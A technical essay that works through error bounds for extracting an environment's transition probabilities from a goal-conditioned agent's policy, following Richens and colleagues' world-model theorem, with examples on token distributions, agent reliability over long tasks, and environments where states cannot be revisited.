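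The proof extends this idea to every immediate goal at once, using an environment where the probability of each next state is the same whether the agent repairs, waits or calls out. Every policy is optimal for immediate goals there, whatever the probabilities are. Any myopic policy is therefore compatible with a transition probability of 0, 1 or anything in between, and no procedure can narrow the range.

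The theorem concerns single entries of the table, but a myopic policy can still contain some information about how they compare. If an optimal robot repairs instead of waiting, repairing must be at least as likely as waiting to leave the machine working. This ranks the two entries but doesn't give the value of either. Richens and colleagues note that knowing the best action for each target is enough for one-step goals.

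The either-or goals in Theorem 1 avoid the problem because both alternatives depend on the same action. The robot judges whether a repair is more likely to succeed or fail, rather than whether repairing works better than waiting. The smallest goal of this kind has a single attempt and a depth of 3. An optimal agent's choice then shows whether p is above or below one half, and each further attempt allows a finer estimate of p.

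### The number of states

|S| does not appear in the error bound for a single entry. The goals only distinguish between s' and "any state other than s'", so it makes no difference how many other states there are. A larger environment may make the agent take longer to get back to s between attempts, but the return is still certain and there is no deadline. An entry therefore has the same error limit in the factory as in a finite, communicating environment with $10^{5000}$ states.

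The number of questions depends on |S|. The factory's table has 2,000 entries, so with ten attempts and a binary search, the outsider needs up to 8,000 questions to fill it in. Nobody could do the same for text. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the policy determines the answers whether or not anyone asks the questions. But each entry has its own either-or goals, and the theorem covers the whole table only if the agent meets the performance condition on all of them.

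A larger state space can also make the bound less informative without changing the formula. If an action can lead to thousands of different next states, most of the transition probabilities must be small. For p = 0.001, ten attempts (m = 10) and δ = 0.5, the error limit is 0.014, which is 14 times the probability itself. An outsider who guessed zero without looking at the agent would be off by only 0.001. Guessing zero is at least as good as the guarantee for every p up to 1/(1 + m(1−δ)), which is 1/6 with these settings. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that, for any given depth, an imperfect agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions, and they consider this intuitive because such an agent needs to model only the more common ones. But when a customer can answer an email in thousands of ways, almost any particular answer is a low-probability transition.

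## How the error grows with the number of possible next states

The error limit for a single transition probability doesn't contain |S|. But predicting the result of an action requires a whole row of the table, meaning the probabilities of all the next states for one state and action. The *row error* is the sum of the absolute errors in that row. It can be as large as 2, if the estimated row gives probability only to states that can't follow. A row of zeros, which requires no knowledge of the agent, has a row error of 1, because the true probabilities add up to 1.

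The same difference appears when statisticians estimate probabilities from samples. With n samples, the largest error in any single probability shrinks like 1/√n, even if there are infinitely many possible outcomes (Cohen, Kontorovich and Livshitz, 2026, *Improved Distribution Estimation in $\ell_\infty$*). But with infinitely many outcomes, no fixed number of samples is enough to keep the summed error small for every distribution (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020, *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*).

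Richens and colleagues bound the error only for single entries. The thresholds and row bounds below follow from their bound by short calculations that are not in their paper.

### Small probabilities

For rare transitions, a guess of zero can be better than the entry bound. In terms of goal depth, the bound beats this guess only if

$$p\;>\;\frac{2}{(n-1)(1-\delta)+2}.$$

At a goal depth of 101 (50 attempts) and a failure rate of 0.1, this threshold is about 0.022. The bound therefore gives some information about a customer's reply with a 1 in 40 chance, but none about one with a 1 in 50 chance. If an action can lead to 100,000 equally likely next states, each has a probability of 0.00001, and the goal depth must exceed about 222,000 before the bound improves on a guess of zero for any of them.

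The bound overstates the error for very rare transitions, though. The procedure rounds their probability p down to zero, so the error is p itself, which is small only because the transition is rare. The rounding happens for every p below (1−δ)/((2−δ)m), which is about 0.0095 with m = 50 attempts and δ = 0.1.

### Adding up a row

Suppose K next states are possible after some action, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$. Adding up the entry bounds gives

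$$\sum_i|\hat p_i-p_i|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}\;\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The last step uses the worst case, where all K states are equally likely. Impossible states add nothing to the sum, because the entry bound is zero when p = 0. So K can be far smaller than |S|. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, each action could lead to at most five of the 20 states.

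The table shows how quickly the required depth grows with K, for a failure rate of 0.1.

| Equally likely next states (K) | Approximate depth at which the bound beats guessing zero | Approximate depth for a row error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 890 |
| 100 | 220 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,200 | 222,000 |
| 100,000 | 222,000 | 22 million |

These depths are similar to the sample sizes needed to estimate the probabilities directly. For an optimal agent, the entry bound is √(p(1−p)/m), which is also the standard deviation of the frequency an outsider would observe by trying the action m times. The guarantee is therefore about as good as a record of m trials, and the number of trials needed to learn a distribution also grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

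Other procedures need less depth, but the depth still grows with K. The estimate for an optimal agent is off by less than 1/m per entry, so keeping the total error over a row of 100,000 entries below 0.1 takes a million attempts, or a depth of about two million. With the goals that Cifuentes uses, the total error over a row is of order K(log m)/m. For a target row error ε, the depth then grows roughly like K/ε instead of K/ε².

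### The effective number of next states

The worst case is unusual, because a few next states are normally much more likely than the rest. We can therefore replace K with an *effective number* of next states,

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}\Big)^2 .$$

Using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice shows that the sum of √(p(1−p)) over a row is at most √(K_eff − 1), so

$$\text{row error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2(K_{\text{eff}}-1)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

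K_eff equals K if all K states are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise. Suppose a customer's mail system sends the same acknowledgement 99% of the time, and otherwise sends one of 99 equally likely error messages. There are 100 possible replies, but K_eff is about 4, so the depth for a row error of 0.1 falls from 22,000 to about 660.

In their work on infinite support, Cohen and colleagues call this quantity the half-norm and show that it also governs how many samples it takes to learn a distribution. They point out that it can be infinite. If the i-th most likely outcome has a probability proportional to 1/i², the square roots of the probabilities are proportional to 1/i and their sum grows without limit, even though the ten likeliest outcomes have a combined probability of about 94%.

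K_eff is the α = ½ member of a family of effective numbers called *effective support size*, $(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha})^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. As α approaches 1, the formula gives the *perplexity*, which is the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy. Researchers usually report perplexity for text, but it gives rare outcomes less weight than K_eff does. In the mail example, the perplexity is only about 1.1. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) notes that the logarithm of the effective number is an entropy that never increases with α. K_eff is therefore at least as large as the perplexity. This means a measured entropy gives a lower limit on K_eff, but a guarantee needs an upper limit.

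If an action has only one possible result, K_eff is 1 and the row bound is zero, even if each goal allows only one attempt. This is common in software, where copying a file or running the same program on the same input normally has a single outcome. However, the result has to be certain given the state that the theorem uses, so if a program's output also depends on a clock or on other users, the state must include these.

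### What measurements of text suggest

If the next state is the old text plus one token, K is the size of the vocabulary. The agent chooses its own tokens, so the relevant probabilities are those of the tokens the other person writes. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but language models' predictions on human-written text provide an estimate.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured such predictions for four models with contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. One of the models, OLMo 2 1B, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Longer contexts made the next token more predictable on average, and a growing share of tokens became almost certain. Poems remained harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles. The paper also considers a model of language in which a long text gradually reveals some hidden property, such as its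 topic. For some kinds of text, the uncertainty left once that property is known would have to be below half a bit per character. At 4.79 characters per token, that is less than 2.4 bits per token, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely tokens.

Individual contexts vary widely around this average, however. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions on web documents and found values above 5 in a non-negligible number of contexts. An entropy of 5 corresponds to 32 equally likely tokens if the unit is bits, or about 148 if it is nats.

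To estimate K_eff, we also need to know how quickly the probabilities fall from the most likely token to the least likely. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) ranked Llama 3.1's next-token predictions for Wikipedia articles by probability. Over most of the ranking, down to about the 100,000th token, the probability was roughly proportional to 1/rank^1.8. The highest-ranked tokens did not follow this rule in those measurements, although *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) finds an approximate power law among the highest-ranked tokens too.

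If we apply the rule to all 100,000 tokens, the perplexity is about 8, but K_eff is about 260. The depth for a row error of 0.1 is then about 58,000, compared with 22 million for equally likely tokens. Using the perplexity instead of K_eff would give a depth of about 1,600, which is far too low.

Most of K_eff comes from tokens so rare that the procedure would estimate their probability p as zero. The error for each of these tokens is then p itself, which we can use instead of the larger entry bound. In the power-law example, this reduces the required depth to about 6,200. Most of the remaining error comes from the hundred or so most likely tokens, and the other 99,900 together contribute less than 0.02.

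An estimate with a small row error can still leave out something important. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) studies how to train one language model on another's predictions, and reports that keeping only the most likely tokens removes useful information, even though the other tokens have little probability. If one customer in a thousand replies with a legal threat, estimating the probability of that reply as zero adds only 0.001 to the row error, but a firm would want its mail agent to account for such threats.

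Using the effective number therefore reduces the number of sub-goals from millions to thousands, at least for a typical token. That is still a very long chain for any agent. The agent would also have to return to the same text thousands of times, which is impossible if the text keeps growing.

### Whole replies

The agent usually acts by sending a message, then receives a complete reply. If the next state includes the whole reply, there are many more possible next states. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the entropy of a complete output is the sum of its token-by-token entropies, not their average. At 2.4 bits per token, a 50-token reply has 120 bits of entropy, equivalent to about 10^36 equally likely replies. K_eff is at least that large, so no feasible depth gives a useful bound on the row error.

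Replies from another language model may be more predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a "branching factor", the perplexity per token of a model's own output. Training a model to follow instructions and human preferences could reduce this factor from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. These figures leave out the least likely tokens, because Yang and colleagues sampled only from the likeliest ones, with a combined probability of about 90%. But even a factor of 1.2 throughout a 50-token reply would be equivalent to about 9,100 equally likely replies, and the depth for a row error of 0.1 would be at least two million.

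K_eff also depends on a sampling setting called the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the exponent of a power law, so the K_eff of 260 in the example above would fall to about 3 per token. An environment of other AI systems could therefore be much easier to model than one of people, depending on how those systems sample their words.

We could instead treat each token of the reply as a separate step, with the agent waiting while the other person writes. Each row would then have the smaller K_eff of a single token, but there would be many more rows, and the errors would accumulate over the steps of the reply.

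### Goals about sets of states

So far, each question has concerned one next state at a time. The definition of a goal in Richens and colleagues' paper also allows target *sets*. For example, an either-or goal can concern how often a customer's next message accepts an offer, however many different texts would count as accepting it. The number of successes still follows a binomial distribution, where p is now the total probability of the set. Since p(1−p) is at most 1/4, the error in this total is at most

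$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

which is 0.075 at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1.

This leads to a row bound that doesn't contain K at all. Suppose the outsider estimates the total probability of every possible set of next states, then picks any row of probabilities that agrees with all these estimates to within the error limit. At least one such row exists, because the true row qualifies. The chosen row and the true row can therefore differ by at most twice the limit on any set. The row error is twice the largest difference on a set, so it is at most four times the limit:

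$$\text{row error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{8}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A depth of about 890 is enough for a row error of 0.1 at δ = 0.1, whether there are five possible next states or 100,000.

This is better than a record of m trials could provide, because such a record is likely to misrepresent some of the sets by chance, while the agent's performance condition holds for every set at once. So the earlier growth in depth comes from asking about one state at a time. Agents that meet the condition on all goals of a given depth must have more accurate rows than those questions reveal.

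However, the agent now has to perform well on far more goals. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 10^30,103 subsets, most of which are arbitrary lists of tokens. A good mail agent has no reason to know how likely the next token is to be on such a list. The theorem's premise formally includes these goals, but its proof needs only a few goals for each transition. An agent that performs well on goals people care about may meet the condition for sets such as "the customer accepts" without meeting it for every subset. The theorem's guarantee would then cover the probability that the customer accepts, but not the probability of any exact wording.

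### How many questions it takes

A full table has |S|²|A| entries, where |A| is the number of actions. Each entry takes about log₂ m questions with a binary search, or up to about m without one. At a depth of 890, the factory's table takes 18,000 questions with the search or 890,000 without it.

For the 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, the full table has more than 10^10,000 entries. Most are zero, because adding a token to a text can produce only 100,000 different texts. Counting only the 10^1004 sensible contexts estimated earlier, with ten likely next tokens each, still leaves about 10^1005 entries for a single action. An outsider who had asked a billion questions per second since the Big Bang would have asked only about 4 × 10^26.

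Estimating a single transition probability still takes few questions: at a depth of 22 million, a binary search needs only 24. If the result of an action is certain, the outsider can find it using goals about sets of states. The outsider asks whether the next state is in one half of the possible states, then keeps splitting the half that contains it. For 10^5000 states, this takes about 16,600 questions, and each goal needs only one attempt.

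This doesn't affect the claim that the policy encodes a model, because that claim doesn't require anyone to ask questions. Similarly, a calculator that multiplies ten-digit numbers determines a multiplication table with about 10^20 entries. The table is too large to write out, and the calculator doesn't need to store it, but anyone can look up an entry by entering two numbers.

Richens and colleagues argue that no training method can produce a general agent without the agent learning a model of its environment. This conclusion requires only that the policy contain the model. They also suggest that people could extract the model and use it to check whether an agent's plans are safe, which requires someone to ask the questions. They call for research on scalable ways to extract and use the model.

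A safety check wouldn't require the full table, since most possible texts are irrelevant to any particular plan. But even the relevant part can be large. If a mail agent's plan involves ten exchanges, and the customer has ten plausible replies each time, there are ten billion possible conversations. An outsider could check a few of them in detail, but would need some other way to decide which ones matter.

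## How the error depends on the number and depth of goals

### How many goals the premise covers

Richens and colleagues define a single goal as one of three time conditions (now, next or eventually) combined with a set of target situations. Each situation is a state together with the action the agent takes in it. The factory has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs, and any subset of them can be the target, so there are 3 × 2^100 single goals, or about 4 × 10^30, before any are combined.

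There are about 10^61 chains of two sub-goals, and a goal can offer any selection of chains as alternatives. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals is therefore doubly exponential in the depth n. Many of these formulas mean the same thing. For example, "next in the office, or next in the corridor" is the same goal as "next in the office or the corridor". But there are still far too many single goals with different meanings to test.

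The theorem formally requires the agent to meet the performance condition on every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only about m either-or goals for each transition probability, where m is the number of attempts. With 50 attempts, which corresponds to a depth of 101, the proof uses about 100,000 goals for the factory's 2,000 transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues see this as a possible explanation of emergent capabilities, which are abilities an agent wasn't specifically trained to have. An agent that had learned only these 100,000 goals would have enough information about the factory to work out a good policy for any other goal, though it would still have to do the planning.

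The 100,000 goals are also extremely long in the formal notation, because each has to list every possible sequence of results. With 50 attempts, there are 2^50 sequences (about 10^15), each with 101 sub-goals. This is a serious obstacle for an agent that receives its goals in that notation, but less so for a language model, which could read the short English version.

### Goals with two alternatives

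Cifuentes calls the number of chains in a goal its *width*. The either-or goals in the original proof have width 2^m, but his procedure based on runs needs only goals of width 2 if the agent is deterministic. With 50 attempts and an optimal agent, each goal then has two chains of at most 101 sub-goals, instead of 10^15 chains.

This also reduces the number of goals in the premise, though the factory still has more than 10^6,000 goals of width 2 at a depth of 101. The proof needs only about 50 of them for each transition.

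The narrower goals give a looser error bound at moderate depths. For an optimal agent, Cifuentes's bound is 2 ln(m+1)/m, where m is the number of attempts. With 50 attempts and p = 0.5, this is 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the general bound of Richens and colleagues. Cifuentes's bound becomes smaller only after about 680 attempts.

He extends the result to agents that act at random in a separate theorem, which uses the original wide goals. Neither theorem covers an agent that both acts at random and is competent only on goals of width 2. The table compares the error limits for random and deterministic agents, with 50 attempts and p = 0.5.

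| Failure rate (δ) | Error limit if the agent is deterministic | Error limit if the agent may act at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Cifuentes finds this difference reasonable because solving a problem with a random method often takes less understanding than solving it with a deterministic one. He gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, where a well-known random test uses simple facts about arithmetic, while the efficient deterministic test relies on deeper theory.

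He also observes that the goals in the proof hardly test navigation. The robot only needs to judge at the start which alternative is more likely to succeed. After its first action, it could choose every action at random and still be optimal. A random walk in a finite, communicating environment keeps returning to the broken machine, and the robot makes another attempt each time it happens to choose "repair" there.

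A goal depth of 101 therefore means 50 repetitions of the same experiment, not a plan with 101 different steps. A robot that constantly gets lost can be optimal on these goals if it knows p, how often repairs work, but knowing every corridor cannot make it optimal if its estimate of p is wrong.

Moving at random is slow. If the robot spends equal time in all 20 states, it attempts a repair at the broken machine once every 100 steps on average, so 50 attempts take about 5,000 steps. Cifuentes warns that his result for agents that can't see the state might fail if goals included a time penalty, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

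### Slips on long chains

Deeper goals reduce the error bound only if the failure rate stays the same, but an agent that makes occasional mistakes has more chances to make them on a longer chain. We can estimate the effect with a short calculation, which is not in the papers by Richens and colleagues or Cifuentes.

Suppose that each sub-goal carries an independent probability ε of a fatal slip, and that the agent is otherwise optimal. Since the robot can always go back to the machine, a slip is fatal only if the robot never resumes the task correctly. For example, it might lose count and stop after 49 repairs. The chance of completing n sub-goals without a fatal slip is (1−ε)^n, so 1−δ = (1−ε)^n and the bound becomes

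$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\varepsilon)^n}}.$$

This is smallest near n = 1/ε, where the failure rate is about 63%. For small ε, its value there is about

$$\sqrt{2e\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)},\qquad e\approx 2.718.$$

| Chance of a fatal slip per sub-goal (ε) | Approximate best depth | Smallest error bound for p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 3% | 34 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.12 |
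| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.037 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.012 |

If ε is above about 15%, the bound for p = 0.5 is trivial at every depth. With ε = 1%, the bound is 0.12 at a depth of 101 but 3.4 at a depth of 1,001, which is too large to constrain a probability.

This steep rise is partly a result of the Chebyshev inequality, which is very loose when δ is close to 1. If we use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which gives exponentially small tails, the bound is

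$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{2-\delta}{1-\delta}}.$$

With the same slips, this version keeps falling as the goals get deeper, but it never falls below about √ε, which is 0.1 for ε = 1% and 0.03 for ε = 0.1%. Depths far beyond 1/ε therefore don't weaken the guarantee, but they hardly improve it.

A sharper inequality would not remove this floor at p = 0.5, because the failure rate combines mistakes in carrying out the repairs with mistakes in estimating p, and an agent can make either kind without the other. With ε = 1%, an agent that estimates the repair success rate at 59% when it is actually 50% could still meet the same performance condition on sufficiently deep goals.

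The floor limits what we can guarantee from the failure rate, not how good the agent's model is. The outsider estimates p from the agent's first action alone, so later slips don't affect the estimate. If the agent always chooses the better alternative, the outsider can estimate p to within 1/m, however often the agent then fails to complete the repairs. We could credit such an agent's knowledge by comparing it with the best policy that slips equally often, but we would then have to measure the slips and check that they are equally common for both alternatives.

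The calculation also assumes the policy is deterministic, so slips must come from chance events in the environment that the agent always handles badly. If the policy is stochastic, Cifuentes's bound applies and δ must stay below one half. With ε = 1%, this rules out depths above 68, and the error limit for p = 0.5 is smallest at a depth of about 50, where it is about 0.28.

Predicting a whole row requires much greater reliability. In the earlier example of next-token probabilities, with an effective number of 260 next states, summing the general bounds gives a row error of 0.1 only if fatal slips are rarer than about 1 in 140,000 sub-goals. With goals about sets of states, 1 in 2,200 would be enough, provided the agent is this reliable on all the sets.

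### How reliable language agents are

Research on language agents often starts from the same assumption of independent slips. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to calculate the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. If 99% of steps are correct and no mistake is repaired, the model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 690. Making slips ten times rarer makes the achievable task about ten times longer but reduces the smallest error bound only by a factor of about three.

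*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that the accuracy of real models varies over a long task, depending on whether the previous step was correct. After a correct step, the next one is wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% when the agent operates a computer. After a wrong step, these figures are 40.4% and 58.1%.

If each step were a sub-goal and every first mistake were fatal, the smallest error bounds for p = 0.5 would be about 0.21 and 0.28. These figures are only rough illustrations, because a sub-goal can take many steps, which makes a mistake more likely, and agents repair some of their mistakes, which makes a fatal one less likely. Much of the study also concerns failed runs, so mistakes may be less common in general use. But they can be hard to notice, since the final step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed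 runs.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. If mistakes tend to follow other mistakes, accuracy would fall even if time alone didn't make agents less accurate, because more of the later steps come after a first mistake.

Recovery can matter as much as avoiding the first mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. Suppose that a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each sub-goal, and a contaminated run has a 10% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, the long-run failure rate is 3% per sub-goal. If it has a 30% chance of recovering at each sub-goal, the rate falls to about 0.7%, and the smallest error bound falls from 0.21 to about 0.10.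 (These numbers are invented for the example.)

Researchers disagree on whether success rates fall faster or more slowly as tasks get longer than they would if slips were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and reports a faster decline. One model, Qwen3 30B, would succeed on 33.0% of long tasks if its slips were independent, but its measured rate was 22.2%. The ten-model average falls more slowly than the same calculation predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, compared with a predicted 34% or so. On very long tasks, the average was slightly higher, at 52.1%.

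*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) finds a slower decline on chains of software calls made by an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them separately. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. This is partly because a model that handles the early segments of a chain well tends to handle the later ones well too. Another reason is that the grading of a chain leaves out some of the intermediate checks, so the segment and chain figures are not entirely comparable.

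*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent slips as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. If the share of runs that derail stopped growing with depth, the error bound would keep falling as goals got deeper. For example, if GPT-5.5's success rate relative to the best policy stayed at 72.7% at every depth, the bound for p = 0.5 would be 0.026 at a depth of 1,001.

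Failures on the goals in the proof may be dependent, because each goal repeats one transition many times and an agent that can carry out a repair once can probably do it again. But agents can also fail at repetitive work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that every model tested on Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending-machine business, had runs that derailed, and that the derailments did not coincide with the context window filling up.

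No single measured success rate gives the δ in the theorem. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) finds that the length at which agents break down depends on the domain, so an error rate from software engineering may not apply to customer mail. Benchmarks also report averages, whereas δ depends on the worst goal, so a guarantee based on average failure rates would need a different theorem.

### Hours of work and goal depth

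Evaluators often describe an agent's abilities by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. They usually measure task length by how long a skilled person would need. A longer time horizon is evidence that the agent makes fewer fatal mistakes, but we can't convert it into a goal depth.

A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Tossing a coin 50 times and noting the results takes a few minutes, but as a goal of the kind used in the proof, it has a depth of 101. Writing a report might take a person eight hours and have only three sub-goals: find the data, write the text and send it. An agent that can do the eight-hour task hasn't necessarily shown that it can keep track of its position in a chain of 101 sub-goals, or judge which of two such chains is more likely to succeed.

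The success rates differ too. A 50% time horizon describes the agent's chance of success on a sample of tasks. It doesn't measure how well the agent does on its worst task, or how well the best possible policy would do.

### Agents that repeat their mistakes

Lu and colleagues argue that no imperfect agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed bound on goals of every depth. In Proposition 3.1, they claim that for any non-optimal policy and any δ between 0 and 1, there is a goal of some depth on which the policy's failure rate exceeds δ.

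The proof starts from a goal on which the agent falls short of the best policy by a fraction γ. The new goal is to achieve the original one N times, returning to the starting state in between. If the agent falls short by the same fraction each time, its chance of success relative to the best policy is at most (1−γ)^N. This falls to 1−δ or below once

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1-\delta)}{\ln(1-\gamma)}.$$

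For example, if an agent falls short by 1% on the original goal, its failure rate rises above 0.5 after 69 repetitions and above 0.9 after 230.

The proposition covers only deterministic *Markovian* policies, which choose an action using only the current state and the goal. Such policies fail for a simpler reason, which is that they always take the same action in a given state when pursuing a given goal. Suppose the robot's goal is to wait in the engineer's office and later call out there. A robot with a memory could succeed with certainty, but a deterministic Markovian robot has a failure rate of 1, even though the goal has a depth of only 2 and involves no repetition.

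The claim is false for policies that use the history, which include most language agents. For example, a robot could be optimal on every goal except one, where it achieves 99% of the best possible chance. This robot is not optimal, but its failure rate is 0.01 at every depth. The proof doesn't apply to it because the proof assumes an agent makes the same mistake within the repeated goal as on the original goal alone. A policy receives the repeated goal as a new goal, so it may act differently.

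Real agents probably carry many of their mistakes from one goal to another, so the argument is still a reasonable warning. The calculation for such mistakes is the same as for independent slips. Lu and colleagues conclude that guarantees over all goals are unattainable and propose certifying single transitions instead.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a bound on the agent's failure rate only for goals up to a chosen depth. An otherwise optimal agent with a 0.01% chance of a fatal mistake per sub-goal would keep its failure rate below 0.5 up to a depth of about 6,900. But it can't stay under the same bound as the depth grows without limit, so the theorem can't guarantee that its model is arbitrarily accurate.

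## Environments in which no state can be revisited

A goal with 50 attempts requires the agent to return to the same state 49 times. The factory robot can always do this, and Richens and colleagues rely on these returns when they treat the attempts as independent trials with the same probability p. In many other environments, an agent that leaves a state may never return to it.

### Why return is certain in a finite environment

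Richens and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that a finite, communicating environment always has a policy that reaches any chosen state from any other with probability 1. The proof starts with the target state, such as the broken machine, and adds every state from which some action might lead straight there. It then adds the states from which some action might lead to one of these, and so on until every state is included. In each state, the agent takes the action that might bring it a step closer to the target. If the move fails, the agent tries again from wherever it has ended up.

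The map has a longest route, so every attempt takes a limited number of steps. Let q be the lowest chance, across all states, of completing the route from that state. Since q is above zero, the probability of still not having arrived after j attempts is at most (1−q)^j, which shrinks to zero as j grows. For example, if the worst route consists of four moves that each succeed 10% of the time, q is 0.0001, and the chance of not having arrived after 100,000 attempts is below 0.00005.

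### A backlog that keeps growing

With infinitely many states, the chances of reaching a given state from the others may have no lower bound above zero. Suppose a mail agent can have a backlog of any size. Whatever the agent does, the backlog grows by one message with probability 2/3 at each step and shrinks by one with probability 1/3, except that from 0 it always grows to 1. The backlog can go from any size to any other, so the environment is communicating, but the backlog may never return to 0.

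Let h be the chance that a backlog of one message ever falls to zero. Either it does so at the next step, or it grows to two and then has to fall by one twice:

$$h=\tfrac13+\tfrac23h^2.$$

The solutions are 1/2 and 1. The chance of reaching zero before the backlog reaches some size N is (1/2 − 2^−N)/(1 − 2^−N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows, so h = 1/2. From a backlog of ten, the chance of ever reaching zero is about 0.001.

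An environment with infinitely many states can still return to earlier ones. If the backlog grew with probability 1/3 and shrank with probability 2/3, it would always reach zero eventually. Capping the growing backlog at 100 messages also makes return certain, but getting from one message to none then takes about 4 × 10^30 steps on average, and Lemma 1 puts no limit on this time.

In an infinite environment, an agent may also need to navigate deliberately. Cifuentes's proof for agents that can't see the state has them move at random, which works because the environment is finite. Suppose instead that the mail agent can either answer messages, which shrinks the backlog 60% of the time and otherwise lets it grow, or advertise, which always adds a message. Always answering will eventually empty the backlog, but if the agent picks between the two actions at random, a backlog of one message has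 only a 43% chance of ever reaching zero.

### What the procedure estimates when return is uncertain

Richens and colleagues don't consider uncertain return, but we can derive its effect on their procedure in a few lines. Let ρ₁ be the agent's best chance of getting back to s after the next state is s', and ρ₀ its best chance after any other next state. If we ignore for now that the last attempt requires no return, a sequence of m attempts with r successes has a probability of

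$$(p\rho_1)^r\,\big((1-p)\rho_0\big)^{m-r}.$$

Dividing by the same factor, pρ₁ + (1−p)ρ₀, for each attempt turns these into binomial probabilities with a new chance of success,

$$\tilde p=\frac{p\rho_1}{p\rho_1+(1-p)\rho_0}.$$

The factor is the same for both alternatives of the either-or goal, so it doesn't affect which is better. An optimal agent therefore switches near $m\tilde p$ instead of $mp$. The last attempt and any difference in how likely the two first actions are to lead to $s$ shift the switching point only slightly. Both effects fade as $m$ grows, so the estimate approaches $\tilde p$.

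This is the probability that an attempt succeeded, given that the agent returned afterwards. A doctor would make a similar error by judging a treatment only by the patients who return to the clinic.

For example, suppose the mail agent has an empty inbox and sends an offer. Half the time, the customer accepts and the inbox is soon empty again. Otherwise she complains, and the agent has one message in the growing backlog. Then p = 0.5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₀ = 0.5, so the estimate approaches 0.67. With ten attempts, an optimal agent's choices give an estimate of 0.7. The error is 0.2, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 would be 0.158. Deeper goals shrink the bound, but the error falls only to about 0.17.

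| True p | Chance of return after success (ρ₁) | Chance of return after failure (ρ₀) | The estimate approaches | Best chance of completing ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

The error is largest when one of the outcomes is irreversible. If a failed repair destroys the machine, the estimate from ten attempts is at least 0.9, even if repairs succeed only 1% of the time. An agent that knows p exactly may still make the choices that produce this estimate, because they are optimal for the goals it was given.

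Uncertain return multiplies the odds p/(1−p) by the ratio ρ₁/ρ₀, so an outsider who knew this ratio could correct the estimate. But the ratio depends on the same transition probabilities the outsider is trying to learn.

Time limits can cause the same error in the factory. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that the factory closes permanently. The robot can try again immediately after a failed repair, but after a successful one it has to wait for the machine to break again. If the wait is 100 steps on average, ρ₁ is about 0.5, and the estimate for p = 0.3 approaches 0.18.

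Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death might force an agent to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, and therefore to learn a world model. However, an agent can't return from death, so an environment that includes it isn't communicating.

### Histories that only grow

If the state is the full token history, the agent can never return to it, because every message makes the history longer. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write that an agent deployed in the real world can't pass a history back into the environment once it has occurred. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real-world settings allow neither resets nor revisits. They give the example of their own reader, who can never return to the state before reading their words.

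If no state can be revisited, most of the recovery procedure's goals become impossible. Any goal that requires two or more attempts from the same history has a success probability of zero, whichever alternative the agent picks. Every policy therefore meets the performance condition, including one that never answers any mail, so the premise doesn't constrain the agent on these goals at any failure rate. The proof by Richens and colleagues explicitly relies on at least one alternative having a nonzero chance of success, since otherwise the agent has no reason to choose either.

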